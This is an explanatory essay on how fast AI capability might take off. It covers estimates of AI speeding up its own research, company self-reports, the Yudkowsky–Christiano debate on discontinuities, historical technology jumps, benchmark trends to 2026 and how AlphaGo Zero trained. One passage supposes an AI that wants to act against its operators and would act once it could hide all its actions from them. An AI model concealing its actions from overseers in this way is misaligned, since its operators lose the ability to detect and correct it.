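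In a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records. One human contribution, a new method for adjusting the model during training, saved 21 percent. Two of the recent improvements made with the help of AI saved about 1 percent each. METR later tested AI agents on the same problem, as Cunningham and colleagues describe. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human effort kept producing improvements for much longer.

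Easy early improvements also help to explain a much more impressive result from Anthropic. The company gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic notes that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves. A program that nobody has optimised has many easy improvements left, so the competition is probably a better guide to research on methods that experts have already refined.

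In this model, each new generation of AI makes a quick gain, then progress returns to the human pace until a more capable generation arrives. The gains can still add up to an explosion if the improvements each generation finds widen the range its successor can find, and each widening is larger than the last. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond what the agents can find now, which nobody knows. Frequent releases would also make the separate jumps hard to distinguish, so an outsider might see only a smooth curve.

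### What one point of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to determine whether the loop is sustaining itself now. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. They then work out how much one extra point would have to help AI research for the loop to sustain itself.

According to one 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and compute for experiments at the leading companies have also grown about threefold a year. On these figures, tripling the research effort triples efficiency, so the return to research is 1. Epoch AI's data suggest that tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. For the loop to keep its pace without more people or chips, those seven points must triple research productivity, which works out to a gain of about 15 percent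 per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching models had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

They estimate the actual gain by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they estimate a gain of 9 percent per point, which compounds to about fourfold over 16 points.

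The fourfold figure is weak evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. It is also an estimate of people's productivity, and research needs compute as well as people, so research as a whole probably gained less. The calculation also mixes two models, because staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point if spread over 16 points.

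But the loop may now be stronger than the 9 percent figure suggests, because that figure is an average over more than a year and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first eight points had added 4 percent each, the last eight would have needed to add about 14 percent each to reach fourfold, which is almost at the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year rather than threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already have passed it. If algorithms improve only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18 percent.

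The estimate is weak evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself by mid-2026. Two members of the team, writing for METR, call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Capability and efficiency together

Tadepalli uses long-run trends instead of staff surveys to judge whether efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute) and capability (the share of research tasks it can do) are both improving fast enough for an explosion. For each, he estimates a return, the number of doublings produced by one doubling of cumulative research effort. He counts doublings in the supply of AI labour for efficiency, and in the maximum amount of research that could be done with unlimited AI labour for capability. Both returns have to be above 1.

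He estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07, close to the threshold. He pools four estimates to get the efficiency figure, and they range from less than 10 percent growth a year to more than threefold growth. He gives half the weight to a study of how fast the cost of running AI has fallen at a fixed level of performance, after allowing for better hardware.

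Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45. His calculation assumes that only length makes a research task hard to automate, and he estimates how common long tasks are from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

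He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations, the ones where both returns were above 1. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Data on how quickly a company's models were getting cheaper to run would therefore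 be more useful for judging whether an explosion is likely than another test score.

### Why the two estimates differ

Cunningham's team asks whether AI, as companies use it now, helps research enough to keep progress accelerating, and finds that the loop is below that threshold. Tadepalli asks where recent trends would lead as the share of human-only tasks shrank towards zero, and finds a loop roughly at the threshold. While people still do much of the research, many gains in AI labour are lost to waiting for them. Once AI does nearly all of it, almost every gain in efficiency becomes a gain in research labour. Both estimates could therefore be right, with the loop too weak to sustain itself in 2026 but strong enough a few years later.

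Cunningham's team includes compute for experiments in its measure of research effort, while Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. He acknowledges that experiments are one of the biggest potential bottlenecks he leaves out. His appendix gives a growth rate for research inputs that includes experiments. That rate is faster, and putting it into his formula lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate for large experiments is right, meeting both of Tadepalli's conditions would still not be enough.

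However, his model may underestimate the effect of an AI with better judgment than any human researcher, because it treats that judgment only as a gain in efficiency. His results make an eventual explosion plausible, but they probably understate how much a shortage of compute could slow it.

### What the companies report

Most of the evidence about AI research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

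A later Anthropic measure is closer to the input that models of the loop use. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic's staff divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. The share has risen very fast but is still modest. If research needs every task in a fixed proportion, fully automating 26 percent of the work would speed up research by about 35 percent.

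OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also published in September, announced that, "according to our measurements", the company had built an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but according to Fortune (2026), the company admits it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

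Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, so each researcher was not necessarily four times as productive. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's staff may be using agents much more even though the agents haven't become much better at research.

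All these figures come from companies measuring themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". It also warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Outside observers have mostly had to judge from public signs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

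From August to October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. According to Globaia's summary of the review, Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Most of the benefit came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

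A doubling would be a large effect, and METR's finding is stronger evidence than a company's poll of its own staff, even though METR relied on Anthropic's data. But a doubling does not show that the loop is sustaining itself, because a very useful tool could double the pace once without increasing it further, and the leading companies have also been rapidly adding researchers and chips.

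## Whether ability jumps at a threshold or climbs in steps

A fast takeoff could happen without AI speeding up its own research, because researchers working at their usual pace might come across a design, or simply a model size, at which ability leaps. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates the sudden emergence of AGI from an explosive aftermath. A single training run could turn a clumsy system into a brilliant one without AI research then accelerating, and that acceleration could also follow a series of small improvements.

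### What evolution was selecting for

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares two steps in brain size. A chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee, although human and chimpanzee ancestors split only about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. The first quadrupling produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second came with language, mathematics and eventually spacecraft. AI companies keep making their models larger. Most of these increases might bring modest gains, and then one might bring a jump in ability like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

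The essay also maps evolutionary time onto the history of AI research. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the years since AI research began in the 1950s, seven million years correspond to about one year. The essay calls this comparison forced, and nothing suggests that the two processes run at proportional speeds.

Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for doing science, inventing tools or passing on knowledge. A chimpanzee slightly better at these things would hardly have had more offspring, so the abilities could go undeveloped for millions of years even though they were within easy reach. When our ancestors began to benefit from them, progress was quick because so many easy improvements were still available. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to have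 a sales department. Sales would leap once it set one up, but only because of the strange oversight. AI companies are already looking for ways to make their models useful, which should leave fewer easy improvements to find.

AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to better individual brains than to language, which lets a whole group use one person's discovery. But shared knowledge could have a threshold of its own. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the chain of copying breaks at the tenth learner on average, and at 95 percent it breaks at the twentieth. A small improvement in copying can therefore double how long a skill survives, so change might have looked sudden even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. The implications for AI are unclear because language models already learn from the written record of human culture.

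Yudkowsky grants that the curve should look somewhat different when engineers deliberately aim for general ability, but he still thinks the human case shows what is possible. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and much the same brains could later design nuclear reactors. He infers that some fairly small change to a mind must make it far more general, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI researchers might find an equivalent.

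This is a good argument that such a change exists, but it doesn't show that researchers would reach it without first building systems that were partly general and already very useful. Christiano's answer also has a weakness, because companies first train a language model to predict text, and many of its useful abilities are by-products. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom the essay quotes, says that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, showed abilities nobody had predicted. AI developers are a little like evolution in this way, although they can notice a useful by-product within weeks and start improving it on purpose.

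### How wide the human range is

Another argument for a jump is that people differ very little from one another on a scale that includes other animals. *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* considers a forecast in which computers take 15 years to get from the level of a rat to that of a chimpanzee, 35 more to reach an average human and another 50 to reach Einstein. Evolution, by contrast, took about 50 million years and major changes to the brain to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but only about five million years and minor changes to get from chimpanzees to humans. If computers covered the first stretch in 15 years and kept to evolution's proportions, they would need 18 months for the second. The last stretch might take hardly any time, because an average person and Einstein belong to the same species.

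But this scale measures how long natural selection took, and engineers may find different steps hard. AI Impacts also doubts that people are close together in ability in any relevant sense. An AI that can compete with the weakest workers in a job may be far below the best, and how it compares with people will vary by task.

Board games give some evidence about how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability. *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* reports that Go programs took 18 years to get from playing worse than children to beating the best humans. Chess programs took thirty years to get from their first human tournament in 1967 to Deep Blue's victory. Yet the same source says that Go programs took only six months to go from no wins against professionals to beating one of the greatest players. How wide the human range in Go looks therefore depends on whether one starts counting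 at beginners or at professionals. For takeoff, the upper part of the range probably matters more, because an AI has to reach the level of expert researchers before it can replace them.

General ability is also less uniform than skill at a board game, since an AI may be superhuman at some skills before it reaches human level at others. For example, AI Impacts says that by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. But people usually adopt new abilities one at a time. Drivers have used computers to navigate for years, so self-driving cars won't bring a leap in navigation. This doesn't work for every ability, since a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed.

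### When one part is missing

A machine that lacks one essential part may be worth almost nothing until someone adds it. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than enlarging one that nearly worked. An hour before Fermi's nuclear pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but of little use. He also suggests that there is no company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

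An AI could be in the same position. Suppose a model writes and reasons as well as an expert but can't tell when it has made a mistake. Someone has to check everything it does, which may take as long as doing the work. If researchers then teach it to catch its own mistakes, it can suddenly do whole jobs alone, even though only one of its many abilities has changed.

Christiano thinks such jumps are rare where many people are trying, because it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something, and somebody builds that first. He also expects that an AI slightly less capable than one that could transform the world would bring almost as much growth and military power, so the world would be changing quickly before the better version appeared.

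This argument depends on how much effort goes into a field. When Yudkowsky brought up AlphaGo and similar cases, Christiano replied that too few people had been interested to fill in the intermediate steps. He expected far fewer such surprises if AI attracted hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on AI, so a jump today would be stronger evidence against his view than one in 2016.

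AI Impacts gives a reason why spending might smooth out progress. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, and existing guns reach only 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach 500. When they succeeded, bullet speed would jump, but so would the price of a gun, so buyers wouldn't suddenly get much more for their money. In the same way, AI companies would pay for expensive and clumsy versions of a missing part long before a cheap one existed. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well history supports it. The argument also assumes that people can tell which part is missing and roughly what it would be worth.

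Yudkowsky gives an example of a threshold that an AI could approach without anyone noticing. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators. If it could hide only 95 percent of what it does, it would do nothing, because they would catch it, but if it could hide everything, it would act. A small gain in ability would completely change its behaviour, and no company would have invested in making that change gradual, because none was trying to develop the ability to hide. The example assumes an AI with such aims, but it shows that a threshold can matter even if reaching it has no commercial value.

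Christiano gives a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, which allows for such cases. The essay about the debate mostly agrees with him about who bears the burden of proof. It compares AI progress to a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles, perhaps with a few cliffs along the way. Anyone who says that the biggest cliff yet is just out of sight needs a specific reason to think so.

### Counting the cliffs

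People can easily keep trading analogies, answering the atomic bomb with the Industrial Revolution, which the essay calls "reference class tennis". AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) instead tried to count discontinuities throughout the history of technology.

The researchers measure each discontinuity as the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it took. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years and moderate if it is between 10 and 100. It calls one robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lies well outside any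 plausible continuation, which is a matter of judgment.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 trends (38 by the count in her summary). Ten events caused large and robust discontinuities:

| Event | Record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
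| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
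| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Another five events caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 put some trend at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best extrapolation, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic for the jump to be very meaningful.

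These numbers don't measure how often technology jumps in general, because the researchers chose cases they thought might contain a jump and offered the public rewards for suggesting more. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, a share best read as an upper limit. Even in this selected group, such a jump occurred about once per thousand years of a trend's history. But large, robust jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress, and Grace afterward thought they were more common than she had believed.

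Some of the findings support Christiano. The jumps were concentrated in features that were not quite a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Counting both robust and less robust discontinuities, trends in these features averaged 4.6 each, while the other trends averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure that never filled its holds, and the German army used the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. Perhaps nobody had built such things earlier because few people wanted them. But people very much wanted to send messages across the Atlantic quickly, and the speed record for doing so jumped twice.

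The Atlantic flight is the best real example of a missing part. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but none could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean nonstop until 1919. The first to do so flew at about four times the speed of the best liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once. Christiano could also cite this case, since slightly worse aeroplanes had existed all along and some had fought in a war. Grace notes that the missile of 1957 was similarly predictable. Anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have seen that they would far outpace aircraft once they had enough range.

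Progress often sped up after a jump. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. But faster progress did not always follow. Egyptian pyramid builders went from 62.5 metres to 146.5 within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

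Only two of the trends involved AI, and neither jumped ten or more years ahead of trend. Chess programs improved so steadily that a point four years ahead of trend stood out to Grace. The error rate of AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend. Yet AlexNet persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks, so an advance can change the direction of AI research without being far ahead of trend.

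### Why nuclear weapons are the favourite exception

People who expect a jump usually mention nuclear weapons, because the bomb was both sudden and important. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. How many years of earlier progress that jump represents depends on how the trend is extrapolated. Explosives would have taken about 5,600 years to reach that level if their power had kept doubling every 500 years, which is close to AI Impacts' figure, but about three million years if it had kept rising by the same amount each century.

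Grace lists several features that might explain the jump. The bomb used a form of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, and matter stores far more nuclear energy than chemical energy. A chain reaction needs a critical mass, so half that mass would not produce half the explosion. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth making a huge effort to build one.

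AI shares some of these features. Companies spend far more on it than the Manhattan Project cost, but their spending grew over years in which they were selling weaker systems. Researchers have been pursuing AGI since the 1950s, so its possibility is not a recent discovery either. The closest parallel would be a critical mass for intelligence. Because the existence of such a threshold is in dispute, the bomb can illustrate Yudkowsky's view but gives it little support.

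AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons produced explosions more cheaply than conventional weapons, though the evidence is weak. This fits the argument about the gun, in which a large technical advance comes with an equally large increase in cost. But the cost per ton of explosive would have been a poor guide to what had changed for a government whose enemy could destroy a city with a single aircraft.

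### The record from 2023 to 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest thing to a general measure of AI progress in these years. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. In Epoch's later data, the rate since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

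So the slope nearly doubled once and has stayed about the same since. Christiano's view predicts the steady progress, but neither man's theory required the change of slope. The old rate was about eight points a year. Someone who still expected that rate in September 2026, and who had missed every model released between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, would have seen a gain of 17 points in 13 months. That is about two years of progress at the old rate, so they would have measured a discontinuity of only one year.

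This is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, a unit that suits slower technologies. At 15 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be a jump of 150 points, more than three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. An AI could gain several years' progress in one step, with enormous consequences, and still fall short of what the study counts as a moderate discontinuity.

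ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions, gives a very different picture. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at the start of September. On this test alone, AI went from hopeless to fairly competent in under six months, which looks much more like the world Yudkowsky describes.

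The 62.7 percent comes from the Foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The jump from the March score to 99.9 percent is even bigger, but part of it would come from the change of harness. The Foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with earlier ones.

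Yudkowsky and Christiano found only one question they were willing to bet on, which was whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The result favors Yudkowsky only slightly, because the two disagreed little about the odds and an early gold medal is compatible with either view of takeoff.

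### How the measure makes the jump

The index and the games describe the same models over the same months. One reason they look so different is that a test with a hard pass mark can turn steady improvement into a sudden rise. Suppose that a model makes mistakes at random, that a single mistake ruins a task, and that each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last:

| Mistakes per 100 steps | One-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed |
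|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 2.5 | 97.5% | 8% |
| 1.25 | 98.75% | 28% |
| 0.625 | 99.4% | 53% |

If each generation of models halves an already low mistake rate per step, ability climbs steadily without any jump. But someone who tests the models on one-step tasks will conclude that progress has almost stopped, while someone who uses 100-step tasks will see a useless system become a useful one within three generations.

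The ARC-AGI-3 scores can look just as steady when plotted as the share of points a model won divided by the share it missed. This ratio rose from about 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September. It multiplied by roughly two and a half to three each month in both periods, so the three scores lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Three points are far too few to establish a trend, and nobody could have drawn that line in March, when there was only one.

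The choice of test also affects how sudden progress looks. A test that AI already passes can't track further progress, so designers look for problems that people can solve and AI can't. Scores on these problems start near zero and have a long way to rise if AI learns to solve them, so a single test can make ordinary progress look like a sudden jump. An index that combines many tests is smoother because their scores rise steeply at different times, but it can hide a jump in one important ability.

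The same problem arises over much longer periods. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a graph of world economic output over the last 10,000 years. The output fits a single accelerating curve, so its growth can be called continuous, yet the Industrial Revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if warships had been growing exponentially. But their growth had been accelerating, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

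Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether ability jumps or climbs gradually. The GPT models had mostly continued an older trend on Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Gwern objected that perplexity didn't show the score at which a model would become useful. Yudkowsky said that pointing to a smooth line after the fact was a shell game when the abilities people care about had jumped. Christiano answered that he would happily predict gradual progress in money earned, jobs done or any test in use, and that Yudkowsky should propose another measure if he thought those were the wrong ones.

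Christiano's challenge is fair, because a claim that progress will jump on some measure nobody can name is almost impossible to refute. But Yudkowsky is right that a smooth trend line doesn't show when a model will gain a particular ability. The essay extends the graph to predict that models should reach a perplexity of 0.62 in about 2027, but says that nobody has any idea when one will be able to invent superweapons. Epoch AI's index has the same limitation. At 15 points a year, the best model should score about 182 in September 2027, but somebody will have to test that model to find out what it can do.

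## How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go

Yudkowsky's cases against Christiano included AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It beat the European champion in October 2015. Two years later, DeepMind had a program that learned without any human games and easily beat the versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the world's best players.

### Why computers found Go hard

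In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Black can start on any of 361 points and White can answer on any of the remaining 360, so there are about 130,000 ways to play the first two moves, compared with 400 in chess. For the first four moves, two by each player, there are nearly 17 billion ways in Go and about 197,000 in chess.

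The number of moves would matter less if a program could judge a position without playing it out. Deep Blue and its successors searched huge numbers of chess positions and scored them with formulas that strong players had helped write, based on factors such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. In Go, all stones are alike, and a fight in one corner may depend on a stone in the opposite corner. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, explains that nobody managed to write successful rules of thumb for Go. The best program before AlphaGo, Crazy Stone, needed a head start of several stones to compete with professionals, according to *AlphaGo is born* (2016), a blog post from the day DeepMind announced its result.

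### Elo ratings

An Elo rating measures how strong a player is relative to other players. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

If A's rating is 200 points higher than B's, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, A should win 1 ÷ 1.32, or about 76 percent, of their games. Only the difference counts, so a 200-point lead means the same thing between two beginners as between two champions. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with *e* where the 10 should be. That would give 62 percent, but the paper also says that 200 points correspond to 75 percent, which fits only the version with 10.)

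### The first AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used one kind of neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. The first kind, a policy network, gives every possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict strong human players' moves, using 30 million examples from their games, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). It predicted the human's actual move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier programs from other groups. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by having it play against itself and making the moves that led to wins more likely.

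The second kind, a value network, estimates who will win from a position. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, DeepMind trained it on 30 million games of self-play, which took a week on 50 GPUs (chips originally designed for graphics). Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and have the same eventual winner, so a network trained on whole games may memorise them instead of learning to judge positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), a summary of the DeepMind paper of the same title, reports that the team avoided this by generating each game in three steps. The network that had learned from human games chose the moves up to a random point, the program then made one completely random move, and the network improved by self-play finished the game.

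During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations one line at a time and concentrates on the promising ones. The policy network reduced the number of moves to consider, and the value network reduced how far ahead the program had to look. AlphaGo also played each line out to the end using a much cruder but faster way of choosing moves, and combined the result with the value network's estimate. The search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger one improved by self-play. The team guessed that this was because human players' moves are more varied, which gave the search more options.

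This version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, DeepMind enlarged the networks and began training the value network on games that the whole program, including the search, had played against itself. DeepMind repeated this process several times. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely through this kind of repetition.

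### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random settings, so both outputs are useless at first. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the cycle that improves them.

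The program plays a game against itself, and before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in total. A simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the estimate to the average for every move along the line. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of:

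Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The part after the plus sign favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has hardly tried.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. The network gave move A a probability of 60 percent, and its 80 visits have averaged a result of 0.10. The network gave move B only 10 percent, but its four visits have averaged 0.30. A scores 0.10 + 0.07, or 0.17, and B scores 0.30 + 0.20, or 0.50, so the next simulation tries B rather than A. If B keeps doing well, it might have 1,200 of the 1,600 visits by the end.

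The program then converts the visits into a new set of probabilities, π, which would give B 75 percent. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks its moves at random according to these probabilities, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also adds some noise to the network's probabilities, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gave little probability. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program records the result, z, as +1 for each position where the winner was to move and −1 for the others.

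Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term shrinks as the estimate v gets closer to the actual result, and the second shrinks as the network's probabilities get closer to those from the search. In the example, training would raise the network's probability for B from 10 percent towards 75 percent.

After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent. An equally strong network would win by that margin only about 2 percent of the time. The best network then generates the next 25,000 games. DeepMind's first full run produced 4.9 million games in three days, or 196 batches of that size, about one every 22 minutes.

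AlphaGo Zero started with some knowledge of Go. DeepMind gave it the rules, a method of scoring finished games, a network designed for a 19 by 19 grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

### Why the search makes the loop climb

The search usually chooses better moves than the network that guides it. The network evaluates a position in a single pass, while the search applies the same network to many positions several moves later, when it may be obvious that a group of stones is lost. Averaging these evaluations also tends to cancel out the network's errors. Training the network to match the search's results therefore lets it produce in one pass some of what previously required a search. The next search starts with better estimates and can improve on those too.

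The network also had to learn from the game results, because copying the search alone could reinforce the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly rated a formation as safe, the search would rely on that rating, and the network would then train on the search's choices. But the program would keep losing games with that formation, and training on the results would lower the rating.

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without going round in circles or forgetting what it had learned, as earlier research had suggested a program learning this way might. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones like a beginner, and after 19 hours its play took account of influence, territory and which groups could survive. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners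 learn early.

After training its strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind tested the network without search, always playing the move to which the network assigned the highest probability. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program, so search added more than 2,000 points. But the network alone was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search. By the Elo formula, the network would score about 37 percent against that version.

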